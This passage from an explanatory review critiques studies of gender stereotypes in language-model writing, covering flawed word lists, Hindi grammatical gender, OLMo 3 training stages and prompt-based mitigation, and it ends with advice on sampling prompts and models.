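Kumar and colleagues' figures show that Gemma in English and Falcon in both languages did not lean male when prompts included no personality, although they write that all six models did. Adding a personality raised the male-leaning share in all 12 comparisons. But each figure without a personality comes from only about 150 texts, so its margin of error is around eight percentage points, and only five of the 12 increases are clearly larger than that. A third of the texts without a personality also came from prompts that specified no gender, whereas every prompt with a personality specified a man or a woman.

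Machiavellianism and psychopathy moved the scores towards the male side, and openness and emotionality moved them towards the female side. According to the paper's summary, dark traits strengthen stereotypes while socially desirable traits tend to weaken them. That doesn't fit the results for agreeableness and honesty, which are socially desirable traits but also moved the scores towards the male side. In addition, a male-leaning score is stereotypical only if the character is a man, so a shift in that direction moves a text about a woman away from the stereotype.

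A more basic problem is that the scores are built from word lists that do not measure agentic and communal language. The paper describes the male side with words such as "assertive" and the female side with words such as "nurturing" and "empathetic", but the printed English lists contain none of these. They do include "feudal" and "Welsh" for men and "diabetic" and "Byzantine" for women, and they class "support" and "compassionate" as male.

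Another problem with the comparison between languages is that the printed Hindi and English lists differ greatly, although Kumar and colleagues intended them to match. The Hindi male list includes "mathematics" and "cricket bat", and the female list includes "obedient" and "devoted to husband". Hindi verbs also change with gender. The male list contains *gaya* and the female list *gai*, both of which mean "went". A grammatically correct Hindi description of a woman could therefore lean female because of its grammar alone.

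Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, avoided this problem by translating adjectives into English before analysing them. They studied words for things rather than people, in ten languages with grammatical gender. A classifier trained on nine of the languages predicted noun gender in the tenth with an average accuracy of 58% for Mistral 7B. Accuracy for Hindi was 49%, no better than guessing.

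Three annotators read 50 pairs of texts in each language from the Hindi study. The texts in each pair had the same occupation and gender, but only one had an assigned personality. Most of the annotators judged that text more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that a personality can bring out gender stereotypes. The researchers don't report whether the annotators' choices agreed with the scores, so the result doesn't validate the scores.

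Some of the printed examples show how this might happen. Given the same description of a highly emotional engineer, Gemma expressed pride when writing as a man, calling his blueprint a masterpiece and a testament to his genius, but worry when writing as a woman, who felt a "knot of anxiety" about accidents. The researchers selected these texts by hand, so the examples don't show how common the contrast is.

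### From base model to chatbot

Each stage of the training that turns a base model into a chatbot could change how it writes about women and men. Gadhia and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo 3 with the versions produced by three later training stages. The first stage uses sample answers, the second uses pairs of answers in which one is better, and the third uses tasks that a program can check. The researchers measured the variety and sentiment of the model's stories, how favourably the stories portrayed the person, and which gender the model chose. They did not measure individual trait words.

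The table shows changes relative to the base model. Changes in sentiment are in standard deviations and come from prompts that stated the person's gender.

| After training on | Odds of choosing a woman (95% confidence interval) | Sentiment, women | Sentiment, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | −0.89 | −1.35 |
| Pairs of answers | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | −1.11 | −1.47 |
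| Checkable tasks | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | −1.23 | −1.63 |

Stories about both genders became less positive after further training, but the drop was smaller for women. The base model had almost no gender gap in sentiment, but after each later stage, stories about women were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations more positive than those about men. This pattern disappeared when the model chose the gender itself instead of being given it in the prompt.

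The fall in sentiment contrasts with the results of Nicolas and Caliskan, in which two chatbots used more complimentary words than the base model. The task may explain the difference. OLMo 3 was prompted to write a realistic story that included the person's challenges, and a model that has learned to follow instructions may be more likely to include those challenges.

Prompt wording also complicates the comparison between stages. The researchers gave the base model the opening of a story to continue but gave the later versions a request, so the change from the base model to the first later version combines the effects of training and wording. The three later versions received identical prompts, and between the first and last of them the odds of choosing a woman rose by a factor of only about 1.4, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. All the prompts without a stated gender also included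 an instruction to fill in missing details, with gender as an example. Mentioning gender made "he" less likely in the pronoun tests, so this instruction may have contributed to the high share of women.

Gadhia and colleagues also looked for a cause in the 2.1 million examples from the first stage. Words for women and girls were 7.7% more common than words for men and boys, but when the examples mentioned an occupation, the person was usually male. Neither finding explains a doubling of the odds.

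The ranking of occupations by share of women was much more stable than the overall share of women. A secretary had about eight times an artist's odds of being a woman, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth of the artist's odds. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thaler and others, who traced links between gender and occupation from the training text of an earlier OLMo model into its output. The links were stronger in the base model's output than in the training text, and later training weakened them without removing them. The two studies suggest that a model learns which jobs are "female" from its original training text, and that later training mainly changes how often it writes about women.

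It's unclear whether trait words follow the same path. A model could learn to call women "empathetic" from its original training text, and later training could then strengthen or weaken the habit, but confirming this would require counting such words at every stage. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini, as Mickel and colleagues did, can't separate the two causes, because the models may differ in both. Training can also change which answers are available to count, since instruction-tuned models refused more often to rate features of non-binary people.

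### Attempts to reduce gendered wording

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to reduce gendered wording because it requires no further training. Gao and Kreiss suggest that mentioning gender could help, but warn that a model can comply with a prompt and still be biased. In a second existing test, they told four models to infer the person's gender while completing a description, and all three of the test's bias scores fell in every model. Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format.

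Neither team asked a model to avoid gendered adjectives when describing someone. The closest evidence is from the student experiment, which gave Llama 3.3 a neutral instruction to rely on experience and skills and found only a small gap in its agentic language. The researchers didn't test the model without that instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

A proper test would compare the same requests with and without the corrective instruction and report the rates for women and men separately. A gap can close because the model describes women as more ambitious, describes men as less ambitious, or stops describing character at all. The test should also check whether the text remains accurate. A reference for a kind nurse that no longer mentions kindness is a worse reference, even if the word counts look better. New wording can also carry a stereotype, as Cheng and colleagues argued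 about "independent" in descriptions of women.

### Evidence for a stable pattern

An unqualified claim that models describe women as more communal than men covers prompts, gender cues and models that nobody has tested. Supporting it requires testing a sample of each and estimating how much the gap varies across them.

Suppose a model describes men as more agentic than women by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.4 between prompts. If the gaps are roughly bell-shaped, about 23% of prompts would show the opposite gap. A researcher who used six prompts would get a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.72, even with thousands of texts for each prompt. With 30 prompts, the interval would narrow to about 0.15 to 0.45. The average would then be clearly above zero, but readers given only the average and its *p*-value would not know that the pattern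 reverses for nearly a quarter of prompts.

The prompts should also vary in how they indicate gender. Lutz and colleagues' results suggest that ten paraphrases of one request are much less useful than prompts that use a label, a title, a first name and a pronoun, each in several formats. For comparisons between languages, native speakers need to check each word list separately, and the scoring has to ignore grammatical gender.

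Results for one model don't necessarily apply to other models or to its successors, as Bolzoni and Capraro found when they repeated a 2024 test with newer models. Researchers therefore need to record each model's exact version and the test date, and repeat the same prompts when a new version appears.
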